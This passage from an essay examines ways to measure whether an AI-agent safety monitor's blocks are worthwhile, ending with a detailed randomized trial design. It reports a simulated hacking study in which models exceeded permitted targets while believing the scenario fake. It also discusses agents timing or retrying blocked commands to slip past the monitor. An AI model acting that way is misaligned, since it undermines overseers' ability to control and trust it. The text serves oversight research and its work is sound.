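The forum post that argues against blocking proposes a version of replay for the most serious cases. The monitor blocks as usual, and a classifier rates the severity of each blocked action. If the rating is high enough, the company lets the agent continue in a simulation, where a language model invents the responses to its commands or a person supervises. The company could then learn how far the agent would go without letting it hurt anyone outside the simulation.

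The author acknowledges that a proper investigation of a single incident now takes weeks or months, so the company would have to automate most of the work. The severity rating could also miss a serious attack that begins with a harmless-looking search. And if the company chooses only severe cases, it can't use the results to produce an estimate for all blocked actions. An operator could fix this by also simulating a random sample of the less severe ones, selected with known probabilities, and weighting the results as Stripe weights its released payments.

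Agents may behave differently if they suspect they are in a simulation. Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly believed that at least part of the situation was fake. The software running the simulation also tried to provoke bad behavior, so Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. It doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use.

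A simulation can also understate the danger. If the simulated file system has a backup that the real one lacks, a deletion will look harmless. More runs won't correct this error, because every run will contain the same backup.

Having the monitor predict what would have happened would take even fewer resources. Xu tested this on the data-leak problem. Language models acting as monitors had to predict a second run of the system, with the other customer's data changed, and compare it with the first. The predicted run matched the actual one 1.2% of the time, and the monitors' accuracy was 50.4%, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 90.0% when the monitors received an actual second run and a rule for comparing the two.

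Xu designed the problem to keep the answer out of the first run, so better reasoning could not have solved it. An agent's next step may be easier to predict, and most of the models tested were old. But the consequences of a blocked action also often depend on missing facts. Without information on whether a database has a backup, a monitor can't determine by reasoning alone how much damage deleting the database would do.

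### Near misses and lenient reviewers

An operator may already have real outcomes for actions very similar to those its monitor blocks. If the monitor blocks actions that score 50 or higher, actions that score 49 go ahead, and they are probably much like those that score 50. Economists call a comparison across such a cutoff a regression discontinuity.

Suppose the operator follows 1,000 sessions whose riskiest action scored just below the blocking cutoff of 50 and 1,000 whose riskiest action scored just above it. Damage occurs in 10% of the first group and 3% of the second. Blocking then prevents damage in about 7% of sessions near the cutoff, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Since risk rises with the score even within each group, a careful analyst would fit a trend on each side and compare the trends at the cutoff.

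This method works only if nothing else changes at a score of 50 and agents can't aim for 49. It also requires a score, so an operator whose monitor gives only yes or no would have to find a usable number inside the model. The result applies near the cutoff and is a poor guide to actions that score 95, where a block may prevent far more harm.

When people review held actions, differences in their strictness can provide similar evidence. Suppose an operator assigns 2,000 held actions at random to a strict reviewer and another 2,000 to a lenient one:

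| Reviewer | Actions approved | Approved actions that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,600 | 16 |
| Lenient | 1,800 | 36 |
| Difference | 200 | 20 |

The lenient reviewer approved 200 more actions and allowed 20 more harmful ones, so about 10% of the actions that only the lenient reviewer would approve are harmful. The 95% interval is wide, from about 3% to 17%, because there were so few harmful events.

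The calculation assumes that the lenient reviewer would approve everything the strict one would. If the lenient reviewer is worse at spotting danger, some of the extra harm comes from approving different actions, not just additional ones, and the estimate is wrong. Like the cutoff comparison, this method gives no outcomes for actions that every reviewer would block.

### Lotteries for scarce inspections

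When an organization cannot protect everyone, a lottery is a fair way to decide who gets the protection. If the organization already uses a lottery, researchers can measure the protection's effect without withholding it from anyone else.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners, for example, inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024). Because OSHA tends to choose workplaces with many past injuries, inspected workplaces could have more injuries than others even if inspections reduce injuries. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons can be highly inaccurate even after statistical adjustments.

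Levine (2012) told Congress that people had argued about OSHA's effectiveness for decades. He then learned that California had chosen some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. At the inspected workplaces, injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

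The same researchers then studied a federal program for workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. Between 2001 and 2010, a lottery decided which of 13,251 workplaces to inspect in a given year. According to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the study, being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years in the researchers' preplanned analysis (p = 0.07). Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, so the estimated reduction from an inspection was about 4%.

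The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect, with each inspection reducing serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. The earlier 3% figure may be too low partly because OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. Dividing 3% by the difference in inspection rates between winners and losers, 80% minus 24%, gives about 5.4%. This rough correction ignores timing and does not explain the whole gap. The lottery allows a fair comparison, but the size of the estimate still depends on how researchers analyze the data.

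The lottery also helped Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most. Targeting workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. Choosing workplaces by their past injury records would have been less effective.

If a monitor flags more actions than people can review, the operator could choose some of the actions to review by lottery. Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 actions a day, staff can review 200, and the rest go ahead. Staff could always review the 100 most dangerous and draw another 100 at random from the remaining 900. Comparing the randomly chosen 100 with the 800 that nobody reviewed would measure what review accomplishes, and staff would still review 200 actions a day.

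This reasoning depends on the shortage being real. A company that can automatically block all 1,000 actions can't justify letting 800 through by citing a lack of reviewers. If the unreviewed actions stay blocked, a lottery can measure how much useful work gets done because reviewers overturn wrong blocks, but not how much harm the other blocks prevent.

### When users choose their own protection

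A simple but imperfect way to evaluate a monitor is to compare people who use it with people who don't. Anthropic did this with sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the severity of any harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, which uses a monitor. The gap persisted at every level of severity.

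The figures are consistent with a large benefit from auto mode, but users chose their own modes. Anthropic recommends manual review for risky changes to production systems, so users who follow its advice will do more of their dangerous work in manual mode. Suppose that serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged production sessions and 2% of other flagged sessions, whichever mode people use. If 54% of manual sessions and 5% of auto mode sessions involve production work, the overall rates are 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though neither mode is safer. Differences in the work are unlikely to be large enough to explain the whole gap, but they could explain part of it.

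Looking only at flagged sessions can also distort the comparison. These invented figures give both modes the same amount of harm:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode may look safer here only because the safety systems flag more of its harmless sessions. That could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and give the systems more to react to. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions of each kind there were and how many of each the systems flagged.

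"Manual approval" may also involve less human judgment than the name suggests. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The comparison may therefore be partly between auto mode and no review.

Blocks that users override are misleading for a similar reason. When a user overrides a block, the operator can see what the action does. But users mostly override blocks they believe are mistaken, so these actions are probably safer than the ones they leave blocked.

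### What only a release can reveal

The table compares the methods by the questions they can answer. Random release is included for comparison.

| Method | Was the block correct? | What does the monitor miss? | What would the agent have done next? | How much real harm did the block prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second review | Yes, if reviewers judge well | Rarely | No | Only a rough guess |
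| Planted cases | No | Yes, for the kinds planted | No | No |
| Replay in a copy | Partly | No | Yes, if the copy is faithful | Only harm inside the copy |
| Simulation | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Tests on past incidents | No | Yes, for known incidents | Partly | No |
| Cases near the cutoff | On average, near the cutoff | No | No | Yes, near the cutoff |
| Reviewers of differing strictness | On average, for disputed actions | No | No | Yes, for disputed actions |
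| Lottery for scarce review | No | No | No | Average effect of review |
| Random release | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, except for rare disasters |

The substitutes are often enough for a decision. In the earlier example, a monitor with 400 correct and 600 wrong blocks a day breaks even if each correct block saves 0.375 hours. Suppose the operator estimates from replay that a correct block saves one hour, but thinks the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The monitor then saves between 50 and 650 hours a day after subtracting the time lost to wrong blocks, so the operator should keep it and doesn't need to release anything to decide. Releases become useful for this decision only if the plausible range includes values below 0.375 hours.

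If a monitor always blocks a kind of action, the only way to learn how real people and systems respond to it is to let one through. Testing on a copy of a repository can show that a force push destroys a colleague's work, but not whether the colleague has another copy or would spend a week redoing it. The existing safeguards may also work differently in production than in a test, for example because an administrator forgot to turn one on.

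An operator can also use releases to check whether the substitutes are accurate. They could predict the results of some minor actions by replay, release a random sample of those actions, and compare the predictions with what happened. Researchers similarly used Monedo's random loan approvals to test ways of filling in missing outcomes. Good predictions for overwritten test files would still be weak evidence that replay can predict the damage from a leaked password.

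## Designing a trial that lets flagged actions through

Suppose a company has reviewed its monitor's blocks, replayed some of them, and still can't tell whether one class of blocks is worth keeping. The class covers minor actions by a coding agent, such as deleting old build files or overwriting a settings file in a user's own project. The monitor flags 60,000 of them a month. Letting a harmful one through costs $200, mostly in time the user spends finding and repairing the damage, and blocking a harmless one costs $3. The company considers letting 1% of these actions, or 600, through for a month.

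### A decision the result could change

Blocking is worthwhile when 200π exceeds 3(1 − π), where π is the monitor's precision on this class, so the break-even precision is 3/203, or about 1.5%. The company's reviewers' estimates range from 0.5% to 6%, so a trial could change the policy.

Before the first release, the company writes down what it will do with each possible result:

| Harmful actions among 600 releases | 95% interval for precision | Decision |
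|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Entirely below 1.5% | Stop blocking this class, in stages |
| 4 to 15 | Includes 1.5% | Unsettled, so keep blocking for now |
| 16 or more | Entirely above 1.5% | Keep blocking |

The travel website Booking.com has a similar rule for its experiments. Staff must state in advance which customer behavior they expect to change, how it will change, and which measurements will show it (Lopez Kaufman, Pitchforth and Vermeer, 2017, *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com*). Without such a commitment in a monitor trial, engineers who built the monitor could call ten harmful releases a lot, while colleagues who find it annoying could call the same number a few.

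The company can also use the table to check whether 600 releases are enough. If the true precision is 5%, the trial will almost certainly produce 16 or more harmful actions. If it is 1%, the result has about an 85% chance of being unsettled.

### Which actions can enter the draw

A low risk score can't make an action eligible, because the score estimates how likely harm is, not how bad it would be. The company instead checks the command and its surroundings just before releasing the action. If any check fails or returns no result, the action stays blocked.

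| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| The user has volunteered and owns everything the command can change | Nobody else bears the damage |
| The command can't reach credentials, customer data, production systems or shared repositories | One such loss could exceed the whole budget |
| The command runs without network access | Nobody can recall data that has left the machine |
| The system has just saved a snapshot of the project and tested that it restores | Staff can undo the action |
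| Every other safeguard stays on | A later check may catch what the release lets through |

Releasing only 1% of actions does not by itself keep the damage small. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Meta in which engineers replay recorded requests through new software while some of its calls reach live systems. In one case, a software change sent malformed data to a shared prediction service, and the machines that received it could not serve requests until they restarted. Because one bad request can disable a machine, an experiment can disable many machines even if it accounts for a tiny share of traffic. Meta therefore sends test calls to isolated copies of a service where it can, and elsewhere restricts them to a few designated machines. Over 90 days, programs in the isolated copies of one ranking service crashed or quit abnormally more than 200,000 times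 without directly affecting the machines that served users.

The snapshots make the trial safer but also limit what its results can justify. A deletion that costs $200 when staff can restore the files may cost far more when they can't, so a company that stops blocking these actions because of the trial has to keep taking the snapshots.

### Who may know the assignment

In a clinical trial, a doctor who knows which treatment comes next may let that influence which patient they enroll. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning randomized trials, uses the term "allocation concealment" for the remedy, which is to hide each assignment until it is irreversible. Blinding is a separate precaution that hides the assignment afterward.

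An agent that could predict the draw might save a risky command for a moment when it would go through. Even without a plan to deceive anyone, an agent may learn to retry blocked commands if retrying sometimes works and training rewards finished tasks. A user who could predict the draw might make an extra backup just before a flagged action is let through, so the trial would understate the usual damage. The user might also take that chance to run a command that the monitor was right to stop.

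The company therefore makes only one random draw per task, so retrying an action doesn't give it another chance of release. The draw happens on a server that neither the agent nor the user can query. For simplicity, we assume that each flagged action belongs to a different task. Each task has an independent 1% chance of release, so earlier outcomes don't help anyone predict the next one. Releasing exactly one task in every hundred would keep the numbers even, but anyone who had counted 99 blocks would know that the next task would go through.

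A released action runs like any allowed one, and the agent receives the usual output. The user knows about the trial but not about the individual release. If damage begins, staff restore the files and tell the user immediately. The engineer on call needs access to the assignment record to do this, and the system should log each time someone opens it.

The people who judge the outcomes should not know which actions the monitor flagged, because they may look harder for damage from those. The company can give them the 600 released actions randomly mixed with 600 that the monitor allowed.

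### A cap on losses and a promise to pay

The company limits the trial's total losses to $10,000, enough for 50 harmful actions at $200 each. It has to stop releasing actions before recorded losses reach that limit, because users won't yet have noticed some of the damage. With 20 releases a day and up to three days before users notice a problem, about 60 outcomes are unknown at any time. If 15% of those were harmful, they would add $1,800. The system should therefore stop releasing actions once recorded losses reach about $8,000.

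A cap limits ordinary losses, but a single disaster can exceed it before anyone reacts, and only the eligibility checks protect against that.

Users who suffer damage should get their files back and payment for their time, without having to prove that the monitor would have blocked the action, because the company already knows it released it. Charging these payments to the team that wants the trial gives that team a reason to keep it small. The company can also use the claims to check whether $200 is realistic.

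### How medical trials stop early

Many medical trials have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who review the results as they come in and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, strongly recommends one when participants risk serious injury or death. Members should have no financial stake in the result and no strong prior views on the treatment. A written charter, ideally agreed before anyone enrolls, sets out what they will review and when. Usually only the committee and the statistician who prepares its reports see how the treatment groups compare, because investigators who knew might run the rest of the trial differently.

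Checking a trial's results repeatedly, and stopping once they look significant, raises the chance of a false positive. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, illustrate this with a simulated trial of two equally good treatments. After 143 patients in each group, one treatment had 45 successes and the other 29, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.042). By the end, the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger, so the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.212). Stopping at the earlier point would have meant reporting an effect that did not exist. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports that four such checks raise the false-positive rate from the intended 5% to more than 11%.

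Stopping boundaries correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. Ciolino and colleagues compare three common sets for a trial with five looks:

| Boundary | p-value needed at the first four looks | p-value needed at the last look |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock | About 0.016 | About 0.016 |
| Peto | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | Very small at first, then rising | About 0.04 |

Some committees use simpler rules. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* says its committee may want a difference of at least three standard errors before halting the trial. This threshold is so strict that the number of interim analyses hardly matters.

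These boundaries mainly guard against declaring a benefit too soon. The FDA usually considers it appropriate to require less proof when a treatment seems to be doing harm. *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* describes a trial of a ventilation method for severe lung failure in which the committee checked for higher mortality, with p below 0.01, after 172 deaths and again after 344.

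### A stopping rule for the company

In the company's trial, stopping for harm means ending the releases once it is clear that blocking flagged actions is better than releasing them. The company can use the same p-value threshold of 0.01 and check the results after every 150 releases, pausing until their outcomes are known. The p-value is the chance of seeing at least as many harmful actions as were observed if precision were exactly at the break-even point.

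| Releases so far | Harmful actions that end the trial |
|---|---|
| 150 | 7 |
| 300 | 11 |
| 450 | 14 |

If the true precision is 5%, the trial has about a 62% chance of ending at the first check and a 90% chance of ending by the second. Stopping early saves users from further damage but leaves a rougher estimate. Eight harmful actions in 150 releases would give a precision of about 5%, with an interval from roughly 2% to 10%. That estimate would justify keeping the block but would be too rough to show how much the block is worth.

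Some events should stop the trial without a statistical test, such as a loss above $1,000, a snapshot that doesn't restore, or any damage outside the user's project. Companies differ on whether software should make such decisions. Meta's system automatically cancels an experiment when a connected service shows sustained trouble. Over three months, it cancelled about 5% of the experiments on one ranking service. Booking.com can trace an experiment's effect on its business within a minute and lets anyone in the company stop a harmful one, but it chose not to automate the decision because weighing the harm against what the experiment could teach takes judgment.

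Automatic stopping makes more sense for released actions. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (2023) warns that ending a harmless experiment early can lose its benefits, but pausing this trial would delay it by only a few days. Any employee should also be able to stop it. But neither arrangement helps with instant damage. As Nadgowda and colleagues acknowledge, a monitor that checks at intervals can only limit how long a problem lasts.

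### Approval, oversight and notice

The monitor's developers and the managers who want fewer interruptions both have a stake in the result, so neither group should approve the trial or watch its running totals. A statistician and a software engineer from outside the company could do both jobs, along with someone who represents the users. The FDA doubts that a full monitoring committee is practical for short trials and suggests planned pauses or an independent monitor for the trial instead. Either would suit a trial that lasts about a month.

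These reviewers need separate results for each kind of command and each large customer, not just combined results like those the safety board saw in the six-hospital kidney trial. They also need more power than a medical committee, which normally only advises the sponsor. If the company could overrule them, the people who wanted the trial would decide whether it was too harmful to continue.

The company should tell all its users what the trial involves, including the kinds of commands it may release, what share it will release, the possible damage, and how to join or leave. It can still conceal individual releases, because a person can know that one task in a hundred will go through without knowing which. After the trial, the company should reveal the individual releases and publish the results, even if they are inconclusive.

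*Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, a US federal rule, covers trials of treatments for people in life-threatening emergencies when researchers can't ask them for consent. Researchers must consult the affected communities, publish the plan and its risks beforehand and the results afterward, set up an independent monitoring committee, and inform each patient or a representative as soon as feasible. The rule would not permit a trial that lets flagged actions through, because it requires that patients stand to benefit directly and that asking them is not feasible. A company that can ask its users for consent should provide at least the same safeguards.

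### Reading the result

Suppose first that the company runs all 600 releases without an early stop and 30 of them do harm. The damage costs $6,000, partly offset by about $1,700 saved on the 570 harmless actions. Estimated precision is 5%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. The whole interval is above 1.5%, so the company keeps blocking. At the assumed costs, blocking saves about $430,000 a month, with a range of about $215,000 to $640,000. With the stopping rule, the company would probably have reached the same decision after half the damage or less.

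Now suppose that only six releases do harm. The damage costs $1,200, which is less than the $1,782 saved on harmless actions. Estimated precision is 1%, which suggests the block loses money. But the interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.2%, so the block could be doing anything from losing $135,000 a month to saving $83,000. The trial hasn't settled whether the block saves money, and the company has several ways to proceed.

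The cheapest option is to measure the cost of a wrong block more carefully, which requires no releases. If a wrong block costs $5, the break-even precision rises to 2.4%, which is above the whole interval, and the company should stop blocking. If it costs $1, the break-even precision falls to 0.5%, which is still inside the interval.

The company could also extend the trial. If 1% of releases still cause harm, the company will need about 2,500 releases in total to bring the top of the interval below 1.5%. The extra 1,900 would cause about $3,800 of damage, far less than the $58,000 a month that the block wastes if precision is 1%. At the current rate, the extension would take a little over three months. Releasing a larger share of flagged actions would shorten it but would not reduce the number of harmful actions. The reviewers would have to approve the extension as a new trial with its own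 boundaries, because continuing until the interval is narrow enough is the same mistake as stopping at the first significant result.

If five of the six harmful actions are the same kind of command, the company may want to block only that kind. A pattern among six events may be chance, so the company should test the narrower rule on new releases first. Or it could replace the block with a snapshot and a warning to the user, which may prevent most of the damage for less than $3.

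### How the trial can fail

The company may have misjudged how severe the actions are. Suppose a user's project folder synchronizes with a shared drive, and a released deletion removes the files from four colleagues' computers. The snapshot covers only the user's machine. Warning signs include claims well above $200, complaints from people who never joined the trial, and failed restorations. The company has to stop the trial and correct its eligibility check, but it should keep the case in the results, because the same check would have let similar actions through if the company had stopped blocking. If the deletion cost $20,000, it added about $33 to the average cost per release across 600 releases.

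If the trial randomizes each action separately, linked actions can end up in different groups. Suppose an agent writes a new settings file and then deletes the old one. The monitor may block the write and release the deletion, which would leave the project with no settings, though blocking both or allowing both would not cause that damage. A task that appears in both groups is a clear sign of this error. Randomizing by task prevents it, but the actions in a task are then all blocked or all released, and they supply less information. If the 600 actions came from 200 tasks of three actions each, and the outcomes within each task always matched, the margin of error would grow from 1.7 to 3.0 points.

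Staff may also quietly override the lottery. *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues, 2017) describes a hernia trial in the 1990s that assigned operations with numbered, sealed envelopes. The new operation probably required longer anesthesia, so surgeons may have thought it less suitable for frail patients. One surgeon's patients had a median age of 33 in the new-operation group and 69 in the other. Three surgeons' results showed such imbalances, and records revealed skipped envelopes. The problem disappeared once surgeons had to phone a central office for each assignment. The paper also cites a survey in which 16% of clinicians who recruited for trials had kept a log of past assignments to help predict the next one. Some staff may cheat only for convenience. *Planning a clinical research study* mentions trainee doctors who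 held envelopes up to a bright light to avoid the more demanding treatment late at night.

An engineer might cancel releases for an important customer, which the company can detect by counting releases. If the lottery releases 1% of flagged actions and the monitor flags 10,000 from large customers, about 100 should be released. A count of 70 or fewer would occur by chance less than once in 500 trials. The company can also look for faults in the lottery before the trial by running the draw for a week without releasing anything and checking that the actions drawn for release resemble the rest. Booking.com looks for faults in the same way, by running experiments that change nothing.

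A few overrides can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose 30 of the 600 releases would do harm, but staff cancel the 40 that look worst, including 20 of the harmful ones. The remaining 560 have a harm rate of 1.8%, although the true rate is 5%. SPIRIT recommends keeping every case in the group to which the lottery assigned it, but the outcomes of the canceled releases are missing. The company can only report a range, from 10 harmful actions in 600 if all the canceled ones would have been harmless to 50 if all would have been harmful.

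Managers can do damage by applying a sound trial result to severe cases that the trial did not cover. After the trial with six harmful releases, someone may say that "the monitor's precision is 1%" and propose to unblock commands that touch customer records. The trial included no such commands, and their costs are different. If a harmful one costs $50,000 and a wrong block still costs $3, blocking saves money whenever more than about one flagged command in 17,000 is harmful. Even 600 releases of those commands without harm would be too few to show that the rate is lower than that. The company should always state which class of actions a result covers, because a single precision figure for the whole monitor makes this error more likely.

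Finally, the trial may never end. Abraham Wald devised a test for wartime factories in which inspectors kept sampling until the evidence favored one of two hypotheses. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* warns that a trial run this way may never reach a decision if the true effect lies between the two. The company faces the same problem if precision is close to 1.5%. One sign of it is that the company keeps extending the trial, promising each time that a few hundred more releases will be enough.

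Medical trials use futility rules, which end a trial that is unlikely to succeed. Ciolino and colleagues report that investigators typically set the cutoff at a 10% to 20% chance of success. One stroke trial stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. If three of the company's first 300 releases do harm and the rate stays the same, the chance of a settled result by 600 releases is only about 5%. The reviewers should then end the trial or approve a larger one of realistic size.

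A deadline also helps. *Efficacy of Intact Cord Resuscitation Compared to Immediate Cord Clamping*, the plan for a trial in newborns, lets the safety board recommend stopping if the trial has enrolled less than a quarter of its target after two years. The company could end all releases after 2,500 actions, after six months, or when it replaces the monitor, whichever comes first, and keep blocking flagged actions if the results are still inconclusive. If it wants a permanent holdout like Stripe's, it should have to seek approval again each year and show the reviewers the past year's losses.
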